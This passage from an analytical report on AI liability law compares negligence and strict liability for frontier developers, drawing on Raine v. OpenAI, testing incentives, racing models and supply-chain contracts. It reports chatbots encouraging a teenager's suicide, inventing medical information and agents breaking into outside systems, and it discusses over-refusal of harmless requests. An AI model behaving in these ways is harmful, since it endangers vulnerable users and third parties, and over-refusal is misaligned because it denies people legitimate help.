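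Ramakrishnan also denies that the distinction between care and activity can support Weil's argument. He cites Stephen Gilles's 1992 article, *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, for the point that many risky decisions can be described as either too little care or too much activity. Driving in thick fog, for instance, adds a trip, but it may also be careless. Ramakrishnan finds it more natural to call the release of a model with a large remaining risk careless than excessive.

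He accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims. Few judges would let a jury decide whether a lorry driver should have taken the direct road instead of a longer, more scenic one, even though the detour puts more pedestrians at risk. But he attributes this partly to social norms, which tolerate unnecessary driving but not the release of a dangerous AI system. Jurors would also not be told about the economic distinction. Under California's standard instructions, they would consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told them it could not have prevented its model's behaviour might risk punitive damages for releasing the model anyway.

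Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged encouragement, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. The lack of cases is weak evidence about the law, because courts have had no chance to rule on the defence. A company that can point to its testing has little reason to choose a defence that makes it look reckless.

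The drug case shows that negligence can apply to a release decision, but not that it would lead to the right number of deployments. Suppose a sixth deployment would gain $500 million and leave $3 billion of expected harm. A court could plausibly consider that product too dangerous to release, like the kind described in *Lance*. The biology assistant is harder to judge, because to find its release negligent, a court would have to estimate that its full cost was $400 million, against gains of $300 million.

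According to Shavell, this lack of information is probably why courts seldom treat an entire activity as negligent. Ramakrishnan responds that courts already decide whether products are unreasonably dangerous to sell, however difficult the science. That is a fair point about a single product with a large remaining risk, but it does not help much with how many models a company trains in a year or how many customers it serves. So the objection to Weil's broader claim does not defeat his narrower prediction that negligence would leave many activity choices alone.

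Negligence could still affect a close decision if the developer were unsure how a court would rule. The biology assistant earns $100 million if the developer avoids liability and loses $100 million if it does not, so the developer would cancel the release if it saw a greater than 50% chance that a court would find it negligent. The developer would still release the customer-service agent, which is profitable even if the developer is certain to pay damages.

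A finding that the release was negligent would also make causation easier to prove. The plaintiff would have to show only that the injury would not have happened without the release, rather than what a missing safety test would have revealed. The developer might still argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model.

A court can probably judge how a developer releases a model more easily than how much it releases. Suppose the developer could earn $50 million more by publishing the coding agent's weights than by keeping them on its own machines, but publishing would cause $300 million more in expected harm. Strict liability would lead it to keep the weights private. Under negligence, its choice would depend on whether courts compared the two forms of release. Weil argues that courts do not ask drivers to justify choosing an SUV over a lighter car, which suggests they might not. Ramakrishnan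 expects that a developer choosing the riskier form without a good reason would be more likely to lose. His view is more persuasive here, because the safer alternative is specific and the developer could easily have chosen it.

Courts would find timing much harder to judge. Suppose a developer could delay the main training run for its next model by six weeks to improve security. If it started on time and the model later caused harm, a plaintiff would struggle to show that a reasonable company would have waited six weeks, or any other particular period. A court would not have this difficulty if a developer released a model that had fallen short in the company's own alignment tests, because the court could compare the release with the company's standards.

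### Benefits to people who do not pay

In the example so far, the developer's gain includes every benefit of a deployment. Now suppose that scientists use the biology assistant to find new treatments worth $150 million to patients and others who pay the developer nothing. The assistant is then worth $50 million to society after all costs. Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $100 million and cancels the assistant. Under negligence, the developer deploys it, which is now the right decision.

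Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity when the developer receives only some of the benefits. He thinks this is especially serious for AI because general-purpose technologies, such as computers and the internet, tend to spread their benefits widely. He adds that liability, including strict product liability, has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and that vaccine research revived after Congress shielded manufacturers. But vaccines are an unusually strong case because they also protect people who never take them.

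The usual answer to worries about discouraging innovation fails when a deployment's benefits go largely to outsiders. Shavell argues that when strict liability reduces an activity, the lost activity was not worth its cost, and Weil expects strong incentives to invest in AI even after developers bear its risks. Both points hold for the original example, where strict liability removes one harmful deployment and leaves three profitable ones.

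But negligence leads to the right decision on the biology assistant only because the assistant happens to benefit outsiders enough. The rule in effect gives every careful deployment a $200 million discount, regardless of how much the deployment benefits outsiders. If the assistant brought outsiders only $50 million of benefit, the developer would still deploy it under negligence, at a loss to society of $50 million. If the shopping agent brought outsiders $350 million of benefit, society would gain from its deployment, but the developer would not deploy it under either rule.

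Damages also leave out some harms to outsiders. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights, which helps its rivals catch up and pushes other developers to move faster and take less care. No court would make the first company pay for the accidents that followed. If the biology assistant caused $100 million of such uncompensated harm along with its $150 million of outside benefits, cancelling it would be right after all.

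Courts may already consider public benefits when they choose a rule. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, claims that they balance costs and benefits, as under the Hand formula, when the benefit of a harmful activity is public. On that view, negligence would suit a model that speeds up medical research better than one a developer uses to trade shares for its own profit.

### Paying for the benefits directly

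Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and paying firms a subsidy equal to the benefits they bring to outsiders. In his example, a blasting firm causes $5,000 of harm on each job and brings the community $1,000 of benefit. It should bear a net cost of $4,000, so it pays for the harm and receives $1,000 from the government. In the AI example, a $150 million subsidy would turn the developer's $100 million loss on the biology assistant into a $50 million profit. If the shopping agent brought outsiders $350 million of benefit, a subsidy of that amount would make it profitable too, which negligence alone could not do.

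Weil proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that bring such benefits. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and he thinks letting developers impose risks on others is a poorly targeted substitute. He also points out that liability need not reduce the benefits much if developers can make a model safer without making it less useful.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could calculate the right subsidies. Doing so would be difficult even for cars, and a general-purpose model's uses are far more varied and harder to foresee. This is a serious problem, but courts would face part of it under negligence too, because they have to weigh the same benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable. They can, however, wait until someone is hurt and then consider only that release. For a large deployment with an identifiable purpose, such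 as medical research, a rough subsidy might do better than either rule alone.

Until such subsidies exist, a court cannot assume they will make up for the beneficial activity that strict liability discourages. A legislature could adopt strict liability and subsidies together, but a judge can change only the liability rule. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks judges have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities that benefit outsiders.

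### Harmless requests that a model refuses

Subsidies work even less well for a model's individual answers. Developers can influence how readily a model answers questions about, say, safe doses of a common medicine. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer has to pay whenever someone uses such an answer to harm themselves, the developer may train the model to refuse far more often than it should (over-refusal).

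His example of harm to third parties involves a request for computer code that most people want for innocent purposes but a few could use in an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that users make a million such requests a year, and that each answer is worth $3 to users on average and causes $2 of expected harm to others. Each answer then has a net benefit of $1. The developer earns an extra $1 per answer, because a flat subscription captures only part of the answer's value. Under strict liability it also expects to pay $2 in damages per answer, so it makes the model refuse, and society loses $1 million a year.

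A general grant of any size would not change this decision, because the developer would receive it whether the model answered or refused. The developer would need a payment of more than $1 for each answer to this kind of request. To set such payments, an agency would have to know the value and danger of a great many kinds of answer. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore much stronger against subsidies for individual answers than against subsidies for whole deployments.

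Under negligence, the developer lets the model answer if it expects courts to find answering reasonable. Mistakes by courts would weaken this advantage. In the example, the developer would have the model refuse if it thought its chance of being held liable for the harm was above 50%. Ramakrishnan acknowledges the problem but notes that judges can dismiss whole categories of claims early. For example, courts have ruled that car dealers do not have to check whether customers hold a driving licence, although some unlicensed buyers will cause accidents. If judges dismissed too many claims early, developers would have too little reason to refuse dangerous requests.

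He wants developers to be responsible for plain malfunctions. If a medical chatbot invents information or a companion chatbot encourages a user's suicide, he would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour itself. Making developers pay in such cases would discourage little useful activity. But a developer that had to pay for every plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong might stop offering diagnoses that help many more patients than they harm.

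If strict liability applied only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, most medical questions and everyday requests would remain under negligence. But it would be hard to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan contrasts a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The danger falls gradually across the three, with no obvious cutoff for strict liability. The same skills also help defenders. A developer might release a strong hacking model widely because it would help security teams repair more systems than attackers could break into. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the successful attacks but get no credit for those the security teams prevented.

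## What each rule leads developers to test, record and disclose

Negligence gives a developer too little reason to take care if injured people can rarely prove what it did wrong. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, but they still must show that the model caused the harm. Under both rules, a developer's test results can become evidence against it, so it may prefer not to run the tests.

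### Proving carelessness from outside the company

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to find out what the developer knew about a risk, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Most of this evidence is in the company's test results, internal messages and records of release decisions. The plaintiff can demand relevant documents once the suit has begun, but this is slow and expensive.

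Ramakrishnan doubts that the opacity of AI models will make such cases unworkable. Courts judge car manufacturers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and can judge AI developers the same way without tracing a model's inner workings. He is more concerned about finding experts to explain the evidence. Former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some probably still own shares in their old firms. These organisations also need permission from the developers to test the developers' models.

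He expects victims of egregious model behaviour will usually find enough evidence of carelessness in the end. But the cost and uncertainty reduce the settlements they can expect, and may stop some from suing.

The table below applies this to the $200 billion catastrophe from earlier sections. It assumes that a developer with the comprehensive programme never pays damages, and that a less careful one pays for all the harm if plaintiffs prove its carelessness. The figures are the developer's expected total cost in millions of dollars.

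| Chance of proving carelessness | None | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Cheapest programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 2,010 | 1,050 | 200 | Comprehensive |
| 20% | 800 | 410 | 250 | 200 | Comprehensive |
| 10% | 400 | 210 | 150 | 200 | Advanced |
| 3% | 120 | 70 | 80 | 200 | Basic |

The developer chooses the comprehensive programme only if the chance that plaintiffs can prove carelessness is above 15%. In practice, plaintiffs could more easily prove carelessness against a developer with no safety programme than against one with the advanced programme, so developers would mainly be tempted to fall slightly short of due care.

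For smaller harms, the chance of proof has to be much higher. For example, a monitoring system would be worth buying if it cost $12 million a year and reduced the expected harm from minor cyberattacks from $20 million to $4 million. Under negligence, however, the developer would buy it only if plaintiffs had more than a 60% chance of proving that going without it was careless. Under strict liability, the developer's total cost would be $16 million with the system and $20 million without it, so it would buy the system.

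That result changes if victims often cannot show that the model contributed to an attack. If only half of them can, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages without the system, compared with a total of $14 million with it, so it would not buy the system even under strict liability. It would buy the system only if victims could prove causation more than 75% of the time.

Negligence plaintiffs face both difficulties, though strong evidence of carelessness can ease the second. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might examine causation more strictly if plaintiffs no longer had to show carelessness. These figures could therefore overstate the advantage of strict liability.

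### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The suit over Adam Raine's death shows how much can depend on a company's internal records. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) claims both strict product liability and negligence. They allege that chief executive Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's release up to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google launch by one day. They say this cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They later added a claim that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's safeguards for conversations about self-harm, as eWeek reported in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*.

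In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that it had tested the model for effects on users' mental health and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam Raine already had a mental illness, which could make causation harder to prove.

To decide whether the testing was adequate, a jury would need to know which tests OpenAI had planned, which it ran and what it found. Much of the public evidence so far comes from insiders. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helps represent the Raines, said in a press release that the family's lawyers expect to present evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release.

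The case is still at an early stage. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with similar suits in February 2026. By December 1 there were 33, as The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families will have to rely on negligence, which would make the internal evidence even more important.

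### When testing pays

Testing a model differs from other precautions because its value depends on what the developer does with the results. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) applied the economic analysis of liability to decisions like whether to test.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking ability. If it does, it will cause $400 million of expected harm without special safeguards and $40 million with them. The safeguards cost $100 million, and a test that reveals the ability costs $10 million. Without the test, the safeguards are not worth buying, because they would prevent only $90 million of harm on average. The test lets the developer buy them only if the model has the ability. The table shows the expected costs in millions of dollars.

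| Who pays, and how courts judge care | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 45 |
| Developer under strict liability | 100 | 45 |
| Developer under negligence, if courts consider only what it knew | 0 | 35 |
| Developer under negligence, if courts ask whether it should have tested | 100 | 35 |

Under strict liability, the developer gains as much from the test as society does, so it runs the test. Under negligence, its choice depends on whether courts consider only what it knew. If they do, releasing an untested model without safeguards looks reasonable, and the developer owes nothing. Testing would cost it $10 million and carry a 25% chance of having to buy the safeguards, so it does not test, and victims bear $100 million of expected harm.

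If courts ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the test, negligence also gives developers a reason to test. American negligence law is closer to this approach because its standard of care is objective. But the plaintiff must still prove that the developer should have tested and that the test would have prevented the injury. In the example, the developer skips the test if it thinks the chance that a plaintiff will prove both is below 35%.

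Courts could also judge safeguards by how dangerous the model turned out to be. This might encourage too much testing. The developer would pay up to $75 million for a test that is worth $65 million to society, because part of the developer's gain would come from shifting the remaining harm onto victims.

### How test results become evidence

Testing can give plaintiffs evidence, which these calculations don't take into account. A test that reveals a danger creates a record that the developer knew about it. If the developer releases the model anyway, the record can support punitive damages. It can also help plaintiffs prove causation by showing that the model was capable of causing the harm. This gives developers an incentive not to investigate, and Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive.

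He considers strict liability at best a partial solution. Plaintiffs would no longer need evidence of carelessness to win, but such evidence could still lead a jury to award punitive damages or more money for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but they help make up for cases that plaintiffs cannot prove. In the catastrophe example, where the chance of proving carelessness is 10%, awards of just over 1.5 times the harm would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme again.

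He also argues that strict liability can make evidence of causation more costly to the developer. In the testing example, suppose plaintiffs can prove causation 40% of the time without test results and every time with them. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $45 million if it tests and $40 million if it doesn't, so it skips the test. Under negligence, a developer that tests and installs the safeguards owes nothing for the remaining harm, so testing costs it only $35 million. It therefore runs the test if plaintiffs are sure to prove that skipping it was careless.

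But negligence loses this advantage if the plaintiffs' chance of proving carelessness falls below 87.5%, because the developer then skips the test under negligence too. The comparison between the two rules therefore depends on whether carelessness or causation is harder to prove.

The form of release raises a similar problem. A developer that keeps a model on its own machines can log who uses it, and victims can use those logs to trace an attack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. The coding agent from the earlier example causes $200 million of expected harm if the weights stay private and $500 million if the developer publishes them. If victims can always prove causation in the first case but only 30% of the time in the second, publishing reduces expected damages under strict liability from $200 million to $150 million. Publishing also brings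 in another $50 million of revenue, so the developer chooses the more dangerous release.

Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it carefully keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, it risks paying $150 million for a careless release, so it keeps them private as long as plaintiffs have more than a one-in-three chance of proving that publication was careless. Ramakrishnan makes this argument without the figures. It is persuasive where victims can easily compare the two forms of release but would struggle to identify the model behind an attack.

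Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. They also warn against governance that encourages people to overlook uncomfortable safety information, as the Japanese nuclear industry's did before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

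This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's concern, because the effect of a record depends on what the developer does next. A developer that finds a danger and fixes it can cite the record in its defense against a negligence claim. A developer that expects to release the model regardless of the results has more to fear from testing. Under strict liability, even a good record does not reduce compensatory damages, though it may help the developer avoid punitive damages.

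Monitoring after release can give a developer the same kind of knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A developer that had flagged the relevant conversations would find that argument harder to make.

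Public knowledge of an incident can also prompt lawsuits from people it did not injure. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports about AI agents that broke into outside systems, including reports of the companies' own investigations. The fund and three other groups are suing five developers for court orders rather than damages. A developer deciding whether to disclose an incident has to consider the risk of similar suits.

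Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harmful incidents, or that do not hire independent investigators. A similar penalty could apply to developers that skip tests. In the example above, increasing their damages by just over 12.5% under strict liability would make testing the cheaper choice. But such a penalty applies only after someone wins a suit, so it has little effect on harms that nobody traces to the model. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking their work.

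### What the public learns from lawsuits

Requiring plaintiffs to prove carelessness can benefit people outside the case. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence suits are better than strict liability suits at exposing dangerous corporate behaviour. Ramakrishnan explains that a plaintiff who has to prove fault has more reason to investigate a company's precautions, internal debates and trade-offs. The resulting publicity can harm the company's reputation, and some studies have found that this harm is a stronger deterrent than the damages themselves. He also cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls.

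Information uncovered in a lawsuit against an AI developer could be valuable to regulators and other developers as well as to customers. If a lawsuit revealed that a common safety test missed an important danger, every company using that test could improve it. An injured person has no reason to consider these wider benefits when deciding how much to spend on a case, but to prove negligence they have to look for some of this evidence anyway.

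Ramakrishnan thinks the argument is persuasive but does not justify making every victim prove carelessness in detail. He considers it unfair to impose extra costs on someone with a strong claim so that the public can learn more. He also points out that plaintiffs can win larger awards by showing that a company behaved badly, even when they do not need that evidence to establish liability. The Raines' suit supports this point, because the family makes detailed allegations about OpenAI's testing while also claiming strict product liability.

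Negligence does not guarantee that the evidence will become public, either. Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to teenagers, including one that had already survived a motion to dismiss. A settlement can compensate a family sooner, but it avoids a trial where witnesses would have had to explain the companies' decisions in open court.

### Letting a jury infer carelessness

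Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course between the two rules, which he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. It would let juries infer negligence from plain malfunctions. A plaintiff would need no further evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, because a plain malfunction suggests that the developer either failed to look for a serious danger or knew about it and released the model anyway.

The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets juries infer negligence from certain kinds of accident. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two possible tests for AI. A court could ask whether the model's behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, or whether the behaviour violated a clear safety expectation. A model that encouraged a user's suicide would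 meet both tests.

In the milder version, the jury may, but need not, infer carelessness, and the developer can present evidence of its precautions. This would reduce the problem of weak proof. In the catastrophe example, if the doctrine raised a careless developer's chance of having to pay from 10% to 30%, the advanced programme would cost $350 million in total. If juries also wrongly blamed careful developers 10% of the time, the total cost of the comprehensive programme would rise to $220 million, but the developer would still choose it.

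In the stronger version, the jury has to find for the plaintiff unless the developer shows that it was probably careful. This moves negligence closer to strict liability, because a careful developer will still fail to convince the jury with some probability *s*. The comprehensive programme then costs the developer $200 million for precautions plus *s* times the $200 million of residual harm. A careful developer pays only for its precautions if *s* is zero, as under negligence, and for all the residual harm as well if *s* is one, as under strict liability.

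The stronger version can therefore also affect deployment. If the biology assistant's residual harm came entirely from malfunctions, the developer would cancel the assistant once *s* rose above 50%. Misuse would usually stay under the ordinary rule, because a model that answers an apparently innocent question has not malfunctioned.

Either version would give plaintiffs less reason to search the developer's files, so the public might learn less from their investigations. But shifting the burden of proof would give the developer more reason to keep and present its own records, because it would lose if the evidence on both sides were equally weak. It might still choose tests it expected its model to pass, so plaintiffs would need enough access to its other records to show which tests it had avoided.

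## How rivals and business customers alter a developer's response

A frontier developer competes with several others and sells partly through companies that build its models into their own products. Competition can push the developer towards safety when buyers notice safety, and away from safety when being first is worth more. Contracts with business customers can also change who ends up paying damages.

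### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Competition already gives a developer some reason to protect its own customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that buyers who think a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it. Suppose a safeguard for the customer-service agent would cost $30 million and cut customers' expected losses from $100 million to $40 million. Customers who understood this would pay $60 million more for the safer version, so the developer would add the safeguard even if it owed no damages.

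If customers noticed less than half of the improvement, the developer would leave the safeguard out. Liability could then help, but lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies showing that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. If customers recovered the remaining $40 million in court, the legal costs would exceed $40 million, more than the safeguard's net benefit of $30 million. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak for widely sold products such as drugs and cars, whose faults quickly attract attention, and stronger for products that few people buy.

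Chatbots are widely sold, and their everyday faults are fairly visible. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that public benchmarks and reviews show how often chatbots make things up. But business customers find it much harder to foresee the effects of using an AI system throughout a company.

Trout cites Daughety and Reinganum's *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2010) for the finding that firms tend to spend too little on safety when buyers cannot see it, and that more liability can then help. The effect of competition is less clear. According to Daughety and Reinganum's *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (2016), firms selling close substitutes may spend too much on safety to win each other's customers, while firms selling very different products may spend too little. A developer might also use its terms of service to disclaim liability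 to customers. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* identifies conditions under which a firm does this and then underinvests in safety, so that the law has to limit such disclaimers.

Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are third parties, whom the market does not protect. If the $30 million safeguard protected third parties instead, the developer would add it only if it expected to pay damages.

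Under negligence, courts may hold a whole industry to one standard of care, although some developers can reduce risk more cheaply than others. Trout explains that a uniform standard gives each firm the wrong incentive and can shift sales between competitors. A developer with cheap, effective monitoring stops at the standard when it should do more, while a less capable rival has to overspend to meet it. Under strict liability, each would choose the spending that suited its own costs.

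### A prize for being first

Suppose delaying a release by six weeks to improve security would cost a developer $30 million in revenue and prevent $90 million of expected harm to third parties. Without rivals, the developer would wait under strict liability. It might not wait under negligence, because courts struggle to judge the timing of a release.

Now suppose the developer has two rivals, and whichever company becomes the market leader will earn an extra $6 billion. If the delay lowers the developer's chance of becoming the leader by two percentage points, waiting costs it another $120 million in expected earnings. The total cost of $150 million exceeds the $90 million saved in damages, so the developer releases early even under strict liability.

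Waiting would still be worth $60 million to society, because one of the three companies gets the prize either way. If all three waited, each would have the same chance of winning as before and be $60 million better off. But each could then gain $60 million by not waiting while the other two did.

Strict liability therefore offsets the pressure to race only if waiting would prevent more than $150 million of harm. Below that amount, all three companies pay more in damages but don't delay release. Courts could change the decision by awarding more than about 1.67 times the harm. But awards that high would also make the developer drop the customer-service agent, which is worth having.

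Even a tax could slow the race if it persuaded one company to leave. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race during the period of rapid progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In this model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% with three companies to 53% with two, because each company has fewer rivals to win the prize from.

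In the model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. More research brings success sooner and improves its chance of a commercial prize, but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's stake. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk, by at least

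*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's figures, this comes to 8.3% a month. If the companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

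If each company counted all the hazard its own research added, the threshold would be *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, or 2.75%. The prize would still give each company a reason to hurry. The table compares this case with two others.

| Change to the race | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety research | 75% | 54% |
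| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| All companies follow a common pace | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan's model has no liability rules, but two of these cases resemble them. Requiring more safety research is like a negligence standard that covers precautions but not speed. The companies respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Making each company account for all the hazard it adds is closer to strict liability, and it achieves about 60% of the risk reduction that a common pace would.

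The comparison with strict liability is imperfect. The model leaves out harm to the public, which would increase damages, but it also assumes a catastrophe that would leave the companies unable to pay them. The figures are also illustrative. If the initial risk were 25%, counting all the hazard would reduce it to about 8%, compared with 4% under a common pace, so strict liability would achieve most of the same reduction.

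Liability would reduce risk less if it applied to only one competitor. In the model, when one company slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that strong liability in one country could drive AI development to other countries. Foreign developers would still owe damages for injuries in the first country, but victims might struggle to collect from a company with few assets there.

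Companies that are behind may be especially hard to deter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing, and that they also responded to their opponent's previous move. Companies that expect lawsuits may behave differently, but the result suggests that a liability rule strong enough to restrain the leader could still fail to restrain those trying to catch up.

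A developer can also speed up the race by revealing how it trained a model. Weil concedes that making that developer pay for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Under strict liability, a rival that rushes a release pays for the harm it causes, but the first developer has no reason to consider that harm when deciding what to reveal.

### Costly research and a shared reputation

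Competition can also reduce safety research by dividing the market. Much of this research costs the same however many customers a developer serves. Under strict liability, a single company serving the whole market would fund the $300 million research project from the earlier example, because it would save $600 million in damages. One of four equal competitors would save only $150 million, so it would not fund the project even if it could keep the results secret. If rivals could copy the results, each company would also have a reason to wait for another to pay.

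Trout argues that both problems are likely in AI safety, where ideas spread easily and some questions may need basic scientific breakthroughs. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

Competition encourages safety research that reduces everyday errors, because it gives a developer a better product to sell, but research on preventing rare catastrophes brings little advantage over rivals. As evidence that developers neglect this second kind of research, Trout points to reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of future superhuman systems. These examples are suggestive, but they do not show how much of the neglect is due to competition.

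A serious accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation. This gives developers some market incentive to prevent even third-party harm, but each bears only part of the loss. In the $200 billion catastrophe example, moving from the comprehensive to the maximal safety programme costs $50 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. If the accident would also cost rivals $400 billion in lost business, the extra programme would save them another $40 million in expected losses, because it reduces the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points. The industry as a whole would gain, but the developer would not fund the extra programme under either rule because it would not have to compensate rivals for these losses.

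Trout compares this with American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. But the same concern led them to suppress information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI developers could have similar reasons to police each other and to keep a rival's failures out of court.

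### A model of the supply chain

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much further safety training to do, and finally how much to sell.

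Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *k* is the firm's own safety training, *n* is the provider's, and *ρ* measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's task. The constant *b* sets the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* determines how quickly training reduces them. The constant *a* covers production costs and any accident costs that training cannot remove. In the model, firms are similar and accidents are everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

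At first, only the firms pay for accidents. They tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer firm has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider also has a reason to invest, since firms will pay more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit in fees, so it may invest too little.

Tsoy then adds liability for the provider, which has two opposite effects. Let *v* be the part of this new cost that safety training can reduce and *u* the part that it cannot, and let *w* be the cost of running the model. All are measured on a scale where 1 is the highest price any consumer would pay. Safety spending rises or falls with the product

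(1 − *a* − *w* − *u*)(*b* + *v*).

The second bracket grows because accidents now cost more, and this directly encourages safety spending. The first bracket shrinks because liability makes the model less profitable. Suppose *a* + *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.02, so the product is 0.012 before the change, and suppose *v* is 0.01. If *u* is 0.05, the product rises to 0.0165 and safety spending increases. If *u* is 0.25, the product falls to 0.0105 and safety spending decreases. The two effects balance when *u* is 0.2.

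Lower safety spending does not necessarily mean more harm, because firms that use the model less also have fewer accidents. Tsoy does not compare negligence with strict liability, but the result suggests that they would affect safety spending and use differently. Under negligence, a provider that takes due care would not pay for unavoidable accidents, so *u* would be close to zero and liability would raise safety spending. Strict liability would make the provider pay for those accidents too, which makes its effect on safety spending less certain but does more to limit use.

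The law could also move existing liability from business customers to the developer without increasing the total. In Tsoy's model, this changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profit, because the developer raises its fees to cover the damages. Suppose travel agencies would pay $450 million for the customer-service agent if they faced no liability. If they are liable for its $200 million of residual harm, they pay only $250 million for the agent, and the developer keeps $50 million after safety spending. If the developer is liable instead, it charges $450 million, pays $200 million in damages and again keeps $50 million after safety spending.

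This depends on the agencies understanding the risk and being able to pay. If they expected only $50 million in damages, they would offer $400 million for the agent. Buyers who made the same mistake about the biology assistant would offer $250 million, and the developer would deploy it for a $50 million profit, at a loss to society. Making the developer liable would correct this mistake. Tsoy's result also assumes that the provider and each firm can negotiate over the firm's safety spending. If the provider cannot check what a firm does after signing, which of them is liable matters more.

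### Indemnities and joint and several liability

Companies can also move liability between themselves with an indemnity, a promise to cover damages that another party owes. Trout notes that AI vendors already offer indemnities. In 2023, for example, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims. A customer can also promise to cover claims against the developer.

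If a developer and its business customer both understand the risk and can pay damages, the fee adjusts to reflect who bears the liability, and an indemnity makes little difference to safety. But an indemnity from the customer gives the developer less reason to fix a fault that the customer cannot see, and one from the developer gives the customer less reason to supervise the model.

An indemnity does not bind the injured person, who can still sue either company. The amount they can collect depends on how the law divides responsibility. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while under joint and several liability, each can be made to pay the whole award. A defendant that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the others.

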